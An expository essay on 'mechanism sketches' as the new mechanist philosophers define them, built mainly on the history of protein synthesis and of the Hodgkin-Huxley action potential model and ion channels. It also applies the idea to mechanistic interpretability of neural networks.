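# Mechanism sketches in neuroscience and AI interpretability: how incomplete explanations guide research

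## What a mechanism sketch is

A mechanism sketch is an incomplete description of how something works. It identifies some of the parts and activities that produce a phenomenon, such as the heart's pumping or DNA copying, and leaves gaps where nobody yet knows what happens. A loose group of philosophers of science, the "new mechanists", brought the term into use in the 1990s and 2000s while studying how biologists and neuroscientists arrive at explanations, which often takes decades and many incomplete versions. Descriptions of this kind have since become common in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained artificial neural network do.

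The gaps in a mechanism sketch are in the description. The mechanism runs whether or not anyone can describe it, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out in *Explanation* that many mechanisms ran long before scientists discovered them. On their view, a wrong explanation still describes a mechanism, but one that does not operate in nature.

### Mechanisms and explanation

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In chemical transmission between nerve cells, for example, one cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which drift across the narrow gap to the next cell and bind to receptors there, changing that cell's voltage. Later writers dropped the word "regular" to include mechanisms that run only once. In the version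 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes as broadly adopted, a mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce a phenomenon.

Machamer and colleagues consider a mechanism's activities as important as its parts. Penicillin, for example, cures pneumonia only through what it does. If a mechanism is written as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity. An explanation that doesn't specify which activity each arrow stands for has a gap, even if its list of parts is complete.

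Why should describing a mechanism count as explaining? For much of the twentieth century, the leading account of explanation was the covering-law model, under which explaining an event means deducing it from a general law and the particular circumstances. Counterexamples showed that a sound deduction can leave out the causes. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, one can predict a storm from a barometer reading, but the reading does not explain the storm.

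Biology gave another reason for dissatisfaction. Bechtel and Abrahamsen write that biologists "explain why by explaining how". In their example from cell respiration, cells make at most three molecules of ATP, the molecule in which they store energy, for each oxygen they consume. This regularity could be called a law, but it only restates the phenomenon. The explanation is that the chain of reactions leading to water contains three steps at which the cell makes ATP.

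None of these philosophers claims that all explanation works this way. Machamer and colleagues limited their account to molecular biology and neurobiology and left open whether it applies to other fields. Critics such as John Dupré and James Woodward have objected that this notion of mechanism is so broad that it excludes almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers by listing things that are not mechanisms, including correlations, mathematical proofs and classifications like the periodic table.

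### From explanation sketch to mechanism sketch

The idea of a sketch predates the new mechanists and comes from their main opponent, Carl Hempel, the philosopher who did most to develop the covering-law model. In his 1942 essay *The Function of General Laws in History*, he admitted that historians hardly ever state the laws their explanations depend on. He argued that they usually offer an "explanation sketch", a rather vague indication of the relevant laws and conditions that further research has to fill out. A sound sketch shows researchers where to look for the missing statements. Hempel contrasted it with the pseudo-explanation, such as an appeal to a person's mission in history, which gives researchers nothing to look for.

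Machamer and colleagues do not cite Hempel, and they want researchers to fill in missing parts and activities rather than missing laws. But they keep the idea that an incomplete explanation can guide the work of completing it. They define a sketch by contrast with a mechanism schema. A schema is a shortened outline of a mechanism that leaves out details the field already knows, so whoever uses it can fill it in with "known component parts and activities". In a sketch, the "bottom out entities and activities cannot (yet) be supplied", or there is a gap between one stage and the next that the researcher cannot fill.

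Every field's explanations "bottom out" at the level where its researchers stop asking how the parts themselves work. Molecular biologists stop at molecules, ions and the bonds between them, and rarely go on to the quantum physics of bonding. This level depends on the field and can shift over time, so a description with no gaps for one group of researchers may have one for another.

The standard example of a schema is the line DNA → RNA → protein, which James Watson drew in a 1965 textbook. By then biologists could explain the steps behind both arrows. In the mid-1950s they already supposed that DNA passes its sequence to an RNA template, which then sets the sequence of the protein, but nobody could say how the template did it. The same line would therefore have been a sketch in 1955. Whether a diagram is a sketch or a schema depends on what the people using it could add.

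Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, divides the gaps more finely. In the broad sense, a black box is any part of a description given only by its inputs and outputs. Darden reserves the term for components whose function is unknown. She calls a box grey once researchers know or conjecture its function but not what performs it, and glass when good evidence supports its contents. Discovery moves from black to grey to glass, often in one part of the diagram at a time, so she allows that a sketch may become a schema gradually.

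### Two scales

If the passage is gradual, a two-way division is too coarse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suspects. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, works with two scales. One measures how much of the mechanism a model covers. It runs from the sketch, through schemas that are more or less abstract, to an ideally complete description containing every part, property, activity and feature of organisation relevant to the phenomenon. Hardly any model is complete in this sense, and Craver thinks that one which was would be too unwieldy to use. (Whether more detail always makes a better explanation is a separate dispute.)

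At the far end of sketchiness he places the phenomenal model, which reproduces a system's behaviour and contains nothing about its inner workings. Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen emits is a good specimen:

λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

With the wavelength λ in ångströms, the formula gives about 6562 for n = 3, which is the red line in the hydrogen spectrum, and it gives the other lines for n = 4, 5 and so on. None of its terms represents an atom or an electron. Craver puts Ptolemy's models of the planets in the same class, along with the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the nerve impulse.

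Craver gives a practical reason for not calling a formula an explanation just because it predicts well. Someone who knows the mechanism can also say what would happen under changed conditions, including those in which the formula would fail. He illustrates this with experiments by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. When Povinelli put a trap in the floor of the tube, three of seven animals learned to push from the end furthest from the peanut. They kept to this rule even after he turned the tube over so that the trap had no effect. They seem to have learned a regularity without learning why it held. The experiment provides little direct evidence about scientific models, but it shows what someone who knows only a regularity may miss when the set-up changes.

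Craver's other scale ranks models by how well they match the actual mechanism. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, with few constraints on what they might be. For example, a programmer can simulate part of human vision in LISP without supposing that the brain carries out LISP's basic operations. A how-plausibly model fits what researchers know about the components and their organisation. A how-actually model describes the mechanism that does produce the phenomenon. Reproducing the phenomenon is not enough to move a model up this scale. A slide rule, for example, multiplies numbers correctly using logarithmic scales, but most people do not multiply that way.

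The top grade, "how-actually", differs in kind from the others because it requires that a model describe the real mechanism. Researchers can check whether a model fits the known constraints, but a how-possibly model may be true without anyone knowing it. Calling a model "how-actually" is therefore, in practice, a judgement about the evidence that later evidence can overturn.

A model's level of detail does not determine its accuracy. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that proteins form directly on the DNA double helix, with amino acids, the units that make up proteins, fitting into holes along it. This detailed proposal named the parts, the activity (fitting) and the feature of organisation that would put the amino acids in the right order, but it was false because proteins do not form on DNA. The diagram DNA → RNA → protein gives much less detail, yet it holds for most protein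 synthesis in most species, though retroviruses require an added step from RNA back to DNA.

Machamer and colleagues conclude from such cases that feeling we understand a mechanistic explanation is no evidence that it is right. Gamow's holes make protein synthesis intelligible because we can see how they might produce an ordered protein, even though proteins are not made that way. Detail, if anything, makes the feeling more misleading, because readers easily mistake it for evidence.

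### Filler terms

Sketches also differ in how openly their makers mark the gaps. Readers easily notice a question mark or an empty box in a diagram, but they are more likely to miss a filler term, a word that names a step without explaining how it happens. Craver's list includes "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "process" and "represent". Because these words are verbs of activity, a sentence containing one seems to explain the step that an arrow in the diagram stands for.

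Craver accepts filler terms when their users treat them as placeholders for future work or can replace them with a part or activity that the field already understands. "Coding" is acceptable for DNA because biologists can explain it in terms of bases and amino acids, and they can also explain "transcription" and "translation". A term like "encode" does harm when it stands for an unknown process and people forget that it does. They then have what Craver calls "an illusion of understanding", and they stop looking for the process. Neuroscientists disparagingly call colleagues who draw diagrams that rely on such terms "boxologists".

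One can test a term like "encodes" by asking the people who use it to replace it with something more specific, so the result depends more on them than on the term. If they can, the term is shorthand for something they know. If they say they cannot yet, they are using it to mark a gap in their knowledge. The problem arises when they replace it with another filler term, such as "represents". This test is similar to Hempel's distinction between a sketch and a pseudo-explanation, because both depend on whether the wording leaves something definite to find out.

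### Decomposition, localisation, recomposition

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's 1993 book *Discovering Complexity* is about how researchers fill the gaps in a sketch, and is organised around a flowchart of the choices they face. Researchers start with a provisional account of the phenomenon, then assume that they can divide it into simpler operations and find where these occur. These are working strategies that may not succeed for a given system, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the flowchart has "exit ramps" for cases in which the assumptions fail.

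Decomposition means dividing a phenomenon into operations, or a system into parts. Bechtel and Abrahamsen distinguish the two because different researchers often do them. Biochemists did a functional decomposition when they divided the cell's use of sugar into a series of reactions. Cell biologists did a structural one in 1952, when they used electron microscopes to find that the mitochondrion, a small body inside the cell, has an inner membrane with many folds. No one knew what the folds were for until several years later. Researchers want parts whose operations help explain the phenomenon, and dicing a cell into cubes would not produce any.

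Localisation means assigning operations to parts. If an operation that one group inferred turns out to take place in a part that another group found independently, the operation and the part both become more credible. The Golgi apparatus, a structure seen in stained cells since the nineteenth century, is an example. Many biologists suspected that the staining produced it. In 1949 Albert Claude and George Palade argued that it did, and supported this by making similar-looking structures from materials much like those in the stains. Palade himself later showed that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell concentrates them into packets for secretion. Serious doubts about the structure's existence ended once it had a known function. Bechtel and Abrahamsen call the 1949 reasoning exemplary, although its conclusion was wrong. Localisation can also fail outright, because a mechanism's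 components may be spread throughout the system.

Recomposition means showing that the parts together produce the phenomenon. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, a chapter that applies these strategies to explainable AI, takes recomposition from later work by Bechtel and Abrahamsen. The chapter describes it as an optional stage in which scientists assemble what they have learned into a mathematical or computational model. Recomposition catches errors that the other two strategies can miss, because researchers may be right about what each listed part does and still have left out a part or got the organisation wrong. A working model is a better check than running the mechanism in one's head, because, as Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe, people lose track once several components change one another at the same time.

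### Protein synthesis, 1953 to about 1960

Machamer and colleagues develop their ideas using the discovery of how cells make proteins. A protein is a chain built from twenty kinds of amino acid, and the order of the amino acids determines which protein it is. A full account of the process therefore has to include a source of energy for joining the amino acids, a place where they join and something that fixes their order.

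The biochemist Paul Zamecnik approached protein synthesis by studying the energy it requires. He and his colleagues spun ground-up rat livers in a centrifuge, recombined the fractions in a test tube and watched whether radioactive amino acids ended up in protein chains. This let them find out which fractions the process needed before they knew what was in them. Zamecnik's 1953 diagram shows the formation of ATP, the activation of the amino acids and their incorporation at the microsomes, which biologists later identified as ribosomes along with other bits of the cell. It shows no step that orders the amino acids and no nucleic acid, although Zamecnik knew that microsomes contain RNA. Machamer and colleagues class the diagram as an incomplete sketch, and they consider the missing ordering activity a more serious gap than the missing parts.

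The people closest to the diagram knew about the gap, if Zamecnik's recollection half a century later is accurate. In a 1999 letter, he recalled that his group had known since 1944 that DNA must have some role, and that a 1949 talk by Frederick Sanger had shown that protein sequences do not follow simple repeats. The group could therefore have named what was missing, but nothing in the diagram marked it.

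Watson's diagram of February 1954, by contrast, addresses order but not energy. He knew from biochemists that proteins form in association with RNA, so he moved Gamow's holes from DNA to RNA. The bases along the RNA would form a row of cavities, each amino acid would fit into its matching cavity, and neighbouring amino acids would then bond into a chain. On Craver's second scale this was a how-plausibly model, because it used activities that chemists accepted and was consistent with the evidence then available.

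In 1958, Andrei Belozersky and Alexander Spirin reported the evidence that undid the idea that the ribosome is the template. They found that the composition of DNA varied widely between bacterial species, while that of RNA, most of which is in the ribosomes, stayed much the same. Ribosomes so alike could hardly have the differently shaped holes that different proteins would need. According to Darden, Francis Crick responded in 1959 by working systematically through ways to save the idea, but he left out one possibility, an undiscovered kind of RNA with a composition like that of DNA.

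That possibility was correct. Messenger RNA is a linear copy of a stretch of DNA, and it carries the order to the ribosome. Transfer RNAs, which Crick had postulated in 1958, bring the amino acids. The bases of a transfer RNA pair with matching bases on the messenger by hydrogen bonding, a weak electrical attraction, and this pairing puts the amino acids in order. The ribosome holds these molecules in position and works the same way whichever protein it makes.

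Biologists closed the gap by replacing one kind of activity, fitting into holes, with another, hydrogen bonding. Crick had reasoned from the activity to the part. Because bases are so well suited to hydrogen bonding, he thought there should be some molecule that uses it to line up amino acids. The ribosome turned out not to be the template, but researchers kept the role of template in the sketch. In Darden's terms, the template was a grey box with the wrong contents, which researchers could replace without redrawing the rest. Zamecnik's sketch was useful because what it contained was right, and Watson's was useful because it described the ordering step specifically enough for a measurement of RNA to refute it.

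### Trained networks as mechanisms

Moving these ideas to artificial neural networks takes a few facts about how the networks run. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In the usual design each layer contains two kinds of component. An attention head moves information from one position to another, for instance from a name early in a sentence to the place where the network must continue it. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") transforms the information held at a single position. Each component adds its result to the vector already there, so that with h for the vector at one position, a layer computes

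h′ = h + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the network turns the final position's vector into a score for every possible next token. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one and let the rest of the computation run.

To ablate a component, researchers set its activity to zero, or to its average over many texts, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they instead replace the component's activity with its activity on another input. Suppose a network completes "The opposite of hot is" with "cold" and "The opposite of big is" with "small". If copying one attention head's activity from the second run into the first makes the network answer "small", that head carries information about which word to reverse. If the output doesn't change, the head may be irrelevant, or another head may do the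 same work.

Physiologists have long removed parts of animals for the same purpose, and geneticists disable single genes. Darden warns that removing a part in those experiments may have several effects that are hard to separate, and her warning applies here too. She reports Craver's advice to also stimulate the component and record from it while the mechanism runs, since each method makes up for weaknesses in the others.

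Researchers hope to find features and circuits in a network. A feature is a pattern of activity that they take to stand for one property of the input or output, such as a curved edge in a picture. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a task. Engineers choose the number of layers and how units connect, but training sets the connection strengths, and no one designs the resulting division of labour.

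Kästner and Crook (2024) start from this point in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They argue that once networks are complex enough, researchers do better to study them as biologists study organisms than to treat them merely as artefacts. They criticize the habit of applying one explanatory tool at a time to one decision at a time. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights the important region of the image will highlight the label, but it won't explain why CLIP relied on the label and not the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond to both images and written words, and knowing about these units made the mistake predictable.

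Kästner and Crook's main case is Chris Olah and colleagues' study of how InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves. The team sorted the units of the first five convolutional layers into families by the features they respond to (decomposition and localisation), then traced the connections backwards from the curve detectors to the input. To test whether the units were responding to particular curved objects instead, the team showed them artificial curves in varying colours and fills, and the units still responded. The team then set the connection strengths of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their own description, and it responded to the same images much as the trained circuit did. Kästner and Crook regard this recomposition as a severe test, meaning one that a false description would probably have failed. That seems fair for the curve circuit, which involves some 50,000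 parameters. But they also hope for an account of how a whole network works, and one circuit in the early layers of an image classifier is far too little evidence to support that.

Rabiza argues for the same conclusion by applying the vocabulary of mechanisms to an image network term by term. The network has parts (units, filters, circuits) and activities (filtering, thresholding, pooling). Its set-up conditions are the trained parameters and an input image, its finishing condition is a set of probabilities for the possible labels, and it runs the same way every time. Rabiza adds that single units are often poor candidates for working parts, because their arithmetic in isolation shows little about what they contribute. A researcher studying a network has a complete structural description from the start but may still not have identified its working parts.

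A network can be regarded as a mathematical object, so it is unclear whether it has parts in the required sense. Rabiza assumes in a footnote, without arguing for it, that units are abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the physical hardware, but the same network can run on quite different chips. The idea that explanations bottom out, or stop at a level the field takes as basic, partly eases the doubt. Molecular biologists use hydrogen bonds to explain how amino acids line up without first explaining the quantum physics beneath the bonds, and interpretability researchers can likewise take vector additions and multiplications as their lowest level. Whether they can fill the gaps above that level depends on the network and the task.

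## The action potential: from equations to ion channels

A nerve cell sends signals along its length as action potentials, brief swings in the voltage across its outer membrane. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduce these swings closely, but they warned in the same paper that the equations did not show what changes in the membrane. Biologists took about fifty years to find out, and philosophers still disagree about how much the equations had explained before then.

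### Squid axons and the voltage clamp

The voltage inside a typical resting nerve cell is −60 to −70 millivolts (mV) relative to the outside. During an action potential it rises rapidly to roughly +35 mV, drops to slightly below its resting value and then recovers. For a few milliseconds afterwards the cell is hard to excite again (the refractory period). Hodgkin and Huxley first measured this change in 1939 by pushing an electrode inside a squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre across. Huxley (2002) recalls that the voltage went from about −45 mV to about +40 mV, and that they published the result without explaining why it became positive.

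The explanation they reached after the war involves sodium ions, which are more concentrated outside the cell, and potassium ions, which are more concentrated inside it. The voltage rises when the membrane lets sodium through, because positive charge flows in, and falls when the membrane then lets potassium through and positive charge flows out. This process is hard to study in a freely firing fibre, because the voltage alters the membrane's permeability, which alters the currents, which alter the voltage again. The voltage clamp, an electronic circuit, breaks this loop by holding the membrane at whatever voltage the experimenter chooses, and it measures the current needed to keep it there.

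*A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction* (Hodgkin and Huxley, 1952) summarises the results of the clamp experiments. When Hodgkin and Huxley depolarised the fibre (made its inside less negative), its sodium conductance, the ease with which sodium crosses the membrane, rose quickly and then fell, even though the clamp held the voltage constant. The potassium conductance rose more slowly and stayed high. They concluded that the voltage controls these changes, not the current, because the sodium current followed the same time course even when they lowered the sodium outside the fibre enough to make sodium flow out instead of in.

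### The current equation

They put these results into one equation for the total current I through a square centimetre of membrane:

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + g_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + g_l (V − V_l)

V is the membrane's voltage, measured from its resting value. The term C dV/dt is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor with capacitance C. Each of the other three terms is a conductance multiplied by a driving force, as in Ohm's law. For potassium, the driving force is V − V_K, where V_K is the voltage at which potassium has no net flow. The constant g_K is the membrane's maximum potassium conductance, and n⁴ is the fraction of it available at a given moment. The sodium term has the same form, with m³h as the fraction. The last term is a small leak current of chloride and other ions, and its conductance is constant.

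The variables n, m and h all lie between 0 and 1, and each follows an equation of the same form. For n it is

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α and β depend only on the voltage. Depolarisation raises n and m and lowers h. Since m reacts faster than h, the sodium conductance rises before it shuts off.

The potassium conductance is proportional to n⁴, so modest changes in n have large effects on it. At rest n is about 0.32, and a depolarisation of about 30 mV eventually raises it to about 0.75. This little more than doubles n, but n⁴ rises from 0.32⁴ ≈ 0.0105 to 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.316, so the conductance grows about thirtyfold.

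Hodgkin and Huxley used a power of n because the conductance rises after a delay but falls without one. If n starts at 0 and rises toward 1, it covers 39 per cent of the distance in half a time constant, but n⁴ reaches only 2.4 per cent of its final value. If n instead starts at 1 and falls toward 0, n⁴ loses 86 per cent of its value in the same time. This slow start and prompt fall roughly match the recordings.

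Hodgkin and Huxley fitted all the constants to voltage-clamp records and then, without adjusting them, calculated how an unclamped fibre should behave. To find the speed of the signal, they had to guess a value, work through the equations step by step, and guess again if the voltage ran off towards infinity instead of returning to rest. They arrived at 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 measured in a real fibre. The equations also gave roughly the right shape, threshold and refractory period for the action potential. However, the calculated exchange of potassium per impulse was too large, and they could not satisfactorily explain why.

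### The gap and its outline

The equations specify how conductance changes with voltage and time, but they do not identify what in the membrane changes it. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that potassium might cross only where four similar charged particles all occupied the right place in the membrane. If n is the chance that any one of them is there, n⁴ is the chance that all four are. Sodium might need three activating particles in place and no inactivating particle blocking it, which would give m³h.

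Hodgkin and Huxley warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had pictured, because equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the fibre's behaviour equally well. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted the potassium data better than the fourth, but they did not think the improvement justified the extra complication. For sodium, they could have used a single variable with a more complicated equation, but chose two variables because they were simpler to apply.

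Even so, the experiments had ruled some mechanisms out. Hodgkin and Huxley had started from the idea that sodium crosses the membrane on a negatively charged molecule that carries one ion at a time. On depolarisation, both loaded and empty carriers would first have moved inwards, producing a large outward current before any inward one. No such current appeared, so they dropped this carrier, though not carriers in general. They also found that sodium conductance rises by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 4 mV. A particle with a single charge would need 25 mV to produce that change, so whatever moves must behave as though it carried about six charges. This movement would itself produce a current, but they could detect none beyond the current carried by the ions, so they inferred that the active sites must be sparse, with many sodium ions crossing at each.

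In a recollection that Craver quotes, Hodgkin said that the electrical data could yield only very general information about the molecules, so he and Huxley settled for the "more pedestrian aim" of finding simple equations. Still, they left their successors a fairly definite description of what was missing. It had to be sparse and highly charged, and it had to move when the voltage changed and let many ions through by moving.

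### Pores, carriers and the word "channel"

A few years later Hodgkin and Richard Keynes tracked potassium with radioactive isotopes. They concluded that the ions might cross in single file, several at a time, along a chain of negative charges or through "narrow tubes or channels". In the 1960s Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong, working independently, pursued the second possibility. Hille (1999), in an essay written with Armstrong and Roderick MacKinnon, writes that they assumed ions pass through water-filled pores. They also assumed that the pores are proteins, with different ones for sodium and potassium, and that swinging gates open and close them. Finally, they assumed that drugs that block the current physically plug the pore, and that electrical measurements can reveal the pore's structure. Hille admits that all of these assumptions could have been wrong, and that he chose experiments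 for their potential to show that they were right.

Many colleagues thought this premature. At the Biophysical Society's annual meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists asked anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. In 1969 Kenneth Cole, the senior figure in American biophysics, wrote to Hille that he worried Hille might be pushing some of his channel arguments "pretty far". Hille later recalled that many regarded the thesis as "radical, wrong, or at least untestable".

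Craver says that "channel" was then merely a filler term for a mechanism to be named later. The sceptics did use it that way, since they would accept the word only if it committed nobody to anything. But Hille and Armstrong used it to make claims that experiments could contradict, so in their papers it stood for a how-possibly model.

The main rival was still some kind of carrier. Valinomycin, a small molecule that carries potassium across membranes, showed that a carrier could be highly selective just by binding one kind of ion strongly, whereas a pore that bound ions that strongly would clog. But Armstrong put tetraethylammonium, a positively charged blocker, inside squid axons and worked out from the timing of the block that each conducting unit passed about one potassium ion per microsecond. That seemed too fast for a molecule that must pick up an ion, cross the membrane, release it and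 return. The Lasker Foundation's *Clay M. Armstrong* adds that ions coming from one end could dislodge blockers that had entered from the other, as one would expect if both were in the same tunnel. These results made carriers a poor candidate for the squid's potassium current, but they did not persuade everyone. When Hille and Wolfgang Schwarz extended the single-file theory in 1978 to potassium channels that pass current more easily inwards, three of five reviewers called the paper "uncritical salesmanship".

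A blocker with a long oily tail helped locate the potassium channel's gate. After the gate opened, potassium flowed briefly, then stopped as the blocker drifted in from inside the cell. The blocker was unlikely to get in while the gate was closed, which placed the gate at the inner end of the pore, between the cell's interior and the blocker's binding site. Selective blockers also provided evidence against an idea that Hodgkin and Huxley had left partly open, that one set of sites lets sodium through and then switches to potassium. Tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, stops the sodium current and tetraethylammonium stops the potassium current. It is hard to see how each could stop only one current if both currents used the same sites.

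Size alone cannot explain how a channel admits potassium but excludes sodium. Sodium ions are smaller than potassium ions (radius 0.95 against 1.33 ångströms), so a simple sieve that admitted potassium would admit sodium too. Hille concluded that sodium channels touch the ion directly, although biologists had long assumed that ions cross surrounded by water molecules. He had found that these channels pass some small organic ions, such as hydrazinium and guanidinium, but not methylammonium, and he could not see how a channel could distinguish between them through a full layer of water. Armstrong proposed that in potassium channels a ring of oxygen atoms replaces the water and fits a potassium ion so closely that the ion needs little energy to enter. A rigid ring would be unable to close around the smaller sodium ion, which is more stable in water. If this was right, ions do not keep all their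 water as they cross, and the channel is not a simple sieve, but nobody could check this without seeing a channel's structure.

### How the gates work

Hodgkin and Huxley had suggested that the sodium conductance might shut off because the activating particles change chemically after moving, or because a separate particle moves in and blocks the path. In 1973 Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas reported that when they perfused the inside of an axon with pronase, an enzyme that cuts proteins, the sodium current still switched on almost normally but no longer shut off. This counted against a chemical change in the activating parts, since the enzyme had left those working. Armstrong pictured a ball, attached by a chain to the channel's inner end, that would swing up and plug the pore unless the enzyme had cut it loose.

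In the 1970s Armstrong and Bezanilla also measured the gating current, which charged parts of the channel produce as they move to open the gate. Hodgkin and Huxley had argued that such a current must exist and estimated it at no more than a few per cent of the sodium current. Detecting it ruled out mechanisms in which nothing charged moves within the membrane, and its size constrained the rest. Craver points out that the gating charge apparently plays no part in a nerve cell's signalling, yet every serious model of the voltage sensor has to account for it. Researchers can use such a by-product to distinguish between two models that predict the same action potential.

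All these experiments measured many channels at once, so a smooth rise in conductance could have come either from a membrane that became gradually more permeable everywhere or from a growing number of separate channels, each either open or shut. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann isolated a patch of membrane so small that they could record the current through one channel. The current switched on and off in steps. Their first recordings came from muscle channels that open in response to acetylcholine rather than voltage, but others soon recorded similar steps from sodium channels. These recordings ruled out a gradual change across the whole membrane. They also showed directly that one site passes far more ions than a carrier could. In the joint essay with Hille, Armstrong calls these measurements the final proof of channels.

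### Genes and structures

By 1986 biologists had cloned genes for sodium channels, and in 1987 they cloned the first potassium channel gene, *Shaker*, from the fruit fly. The separate genes settled that the channels are proteins and that sodium and potassium use different ones. The sequences also helped test Armstrong's earlier proposal, based on the gating current, that a helix with regularly spaced positive charges slides past a matching helix with negative ones. He later called this half right, since all voltage-dependent channels contain a stretch, now called S4, that corresponds to his positive helix.

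Once researchers had the gene, they could change the channel one amino acid at a time. MacKinnon used a scorpion toxin that plugs the pore to find out which amino acids line it. His laboratory concluded that four identical subunits form a ring around the pore, which ruled out a pore through any single subunit. Each subunit contributes a loop to the narrowest part, and a stretch of eight amino acids in the loop makes the channel selective for potassium. Other researchers tested the ball-and-chain model on *Shaker* channels and found that the channels' behaviour fitted it.

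In 1998 MacKinnon's group published an X-ray structure of KcsA, a potassium channel from the bacterium *Streptomyces lividans*. It showed two potassium ions in the narrow filter and a third in a water-filled cavity halfway through the membrane. The filter's structure confirmed the guess that ions shed their water and bind to the channel's oxygen atoms, and ruled out the alternative that they cross with their water still attached. Johnston writes in *Bit by Bit, the Structure of the Potassium Ion Channel Emerges* that a bundle of inner helices forms the gate, which agrees with the location Armstrong had inferred using a blocker.

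But KcsA does not respond to voltage, so its structure did not show how voltage opens a gate, the question Hodgkin and Huxley had left unanswered. Structures of voltage-gated potassium channels began to appear in 2003, and one of a bacterial sodium channel followed in 2011. They show four voltage-sensing units, each with its own charged S4 helix, arranged around a central pore. This ruled out a single sensor shared by the whole channel. In animals' sodium channels, one long protein provides all four units. Biologists understand voltage gating much better than they did in 1952, but they still debate exactly how the S4 helix moves.

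### Whether the 1952 model was already an explanation

In 2006 Craver argued that the equations alone did not explain the action potential. He regards them as a phenomenal model and compares the variables n, m and h to Ptolemy's epicycles. An equation doesn't show which of its variables are causes, so being able to calculate a value from it is not enough to explain that value. A flagpole's height, for example, can be calculated from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Craver's main objection is that the equations describe how the conductance changes but leave the process that changes it unknown. He grants that what Hodgkin and Huxley also knew about ions, currents and changing permeability amounted to a mechanism sketch, and so to a partial explanation.

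Craver takes Hodgkin and Huxley's warning as evidence that they agreed with him, but he does not quote their next sentence. In it, they say they consider it established that fairly simple permeability changes are "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" that the equations fit. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, therefore argues that Craver misread the paper and that the model is causal. Armstrong and Hille (1998), who knew well what the equations left out, also write in *Voltage-Gated Ion Channels and Electrical Excitability* that Hodgkin and Huxley "explained" the propagated action potential.

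Marcel Weber first used the model in 2005 to defend a version of the covering-law account, in which phenomena are explained by physical laws. In a 2008 reply to Craver, *Causes without Mechanisms*, he argues that the model is explanatory despite its curve fitting and false guesses about particles, partly because it contains invariant generalisations, which continue to hold when someone intervenes on their variables. This partly answers the objection about causes. In a voltage-clamp experiment, researchers set the voltage and measure the resulting change in conductance, so the experiment shows the direction of causation even if the equation does not. Weber's argument does not answer the objection that nobody knew why the conductance changed with the voltage.

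Kenneth Schaffner calls the model an "emergent unifier", an idea Jim Bogen develops in *The Hodgkin-Huxley Equations and the Concrete Model*. Bogen thinks much of the equations' importance comes from helping researchers apply results from the squid to other neurons. Hodgkin and Huxley expected this to have limits, since some of the constants would have to be very different even if equations of the same form applied to other tissues. Unification alone is also a weak reply to Craver, because Balmer's formula covers many spectral lines without explaining any of them.

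Levy makes the most direct challenge in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, arguing that the model deliberately leaves out molecular details to explain a whole cell's behaviour as the combined result of many small events. On this reading, n describes the state of a large population, and the explanation works whatever the members of that population are made of. Hodgkin and Huxley's inference that the membrane has sparse sites, each passing many ions, supports Levy because it gave them some evidence for this picture. But the omission seems less deliberate than he suggests, since Hodgkin recalled that they settled for equations because they could not identify the molecules from their data. Nobody in 1952 could have supplied the missing details, so the model was not yet a schema.

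Craver's later work suggests that the two sides are trying to explain different things. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, distinguish explaining an event by its causes from explaining a regularity by its underlying mechanism. The gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why a balloon popped when heated with a hairdryer, but it cannot explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that they do. Similarly, the Hodgkin-Huxley equations help explain why a second shock delivered too soon fails to make the axon fire: the sodium conductance is still partly inactivated and the potassium conductance is still high. But they cannot explain why conductance depends on voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley made the same distinction, claiming to have sufficiently explained the fibre's electrical behaviour but only to have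 described the permeability changes empirically.

### Four particles and four sensors

Craver concedes in a note that parts of the equations turned out to correspond to features of real channels, but he calls the match imperfect and "merely fortuitous". The potassium channel is the best test of this. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote n⁴ and imagined four similar particles that must all be in place before potassium can cross. The channel has four identical subunits, each with a voltage sensor, and all four sensors normally have to move before it opens. But their picture was wrong in other respects. Levy notes that no such particles travel from one side of the membrane to the other, and that the channel instead twists into an open shape.

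The number four was partly luck. Hodgkin and Huxley thought that a fifth or sixth power might fit better, and their equation gave too short a delay. Had they followed the data more closely, they would have imagined five or six particles and been further from the truth. Their sodium equation is a useful comparison, because they arrived at it in the same way and it has three activating particles where the channel has four sensors. (Later experiments tie the fourth sensor mainly to inactivation, so even this miss may be less plain than it looks.)

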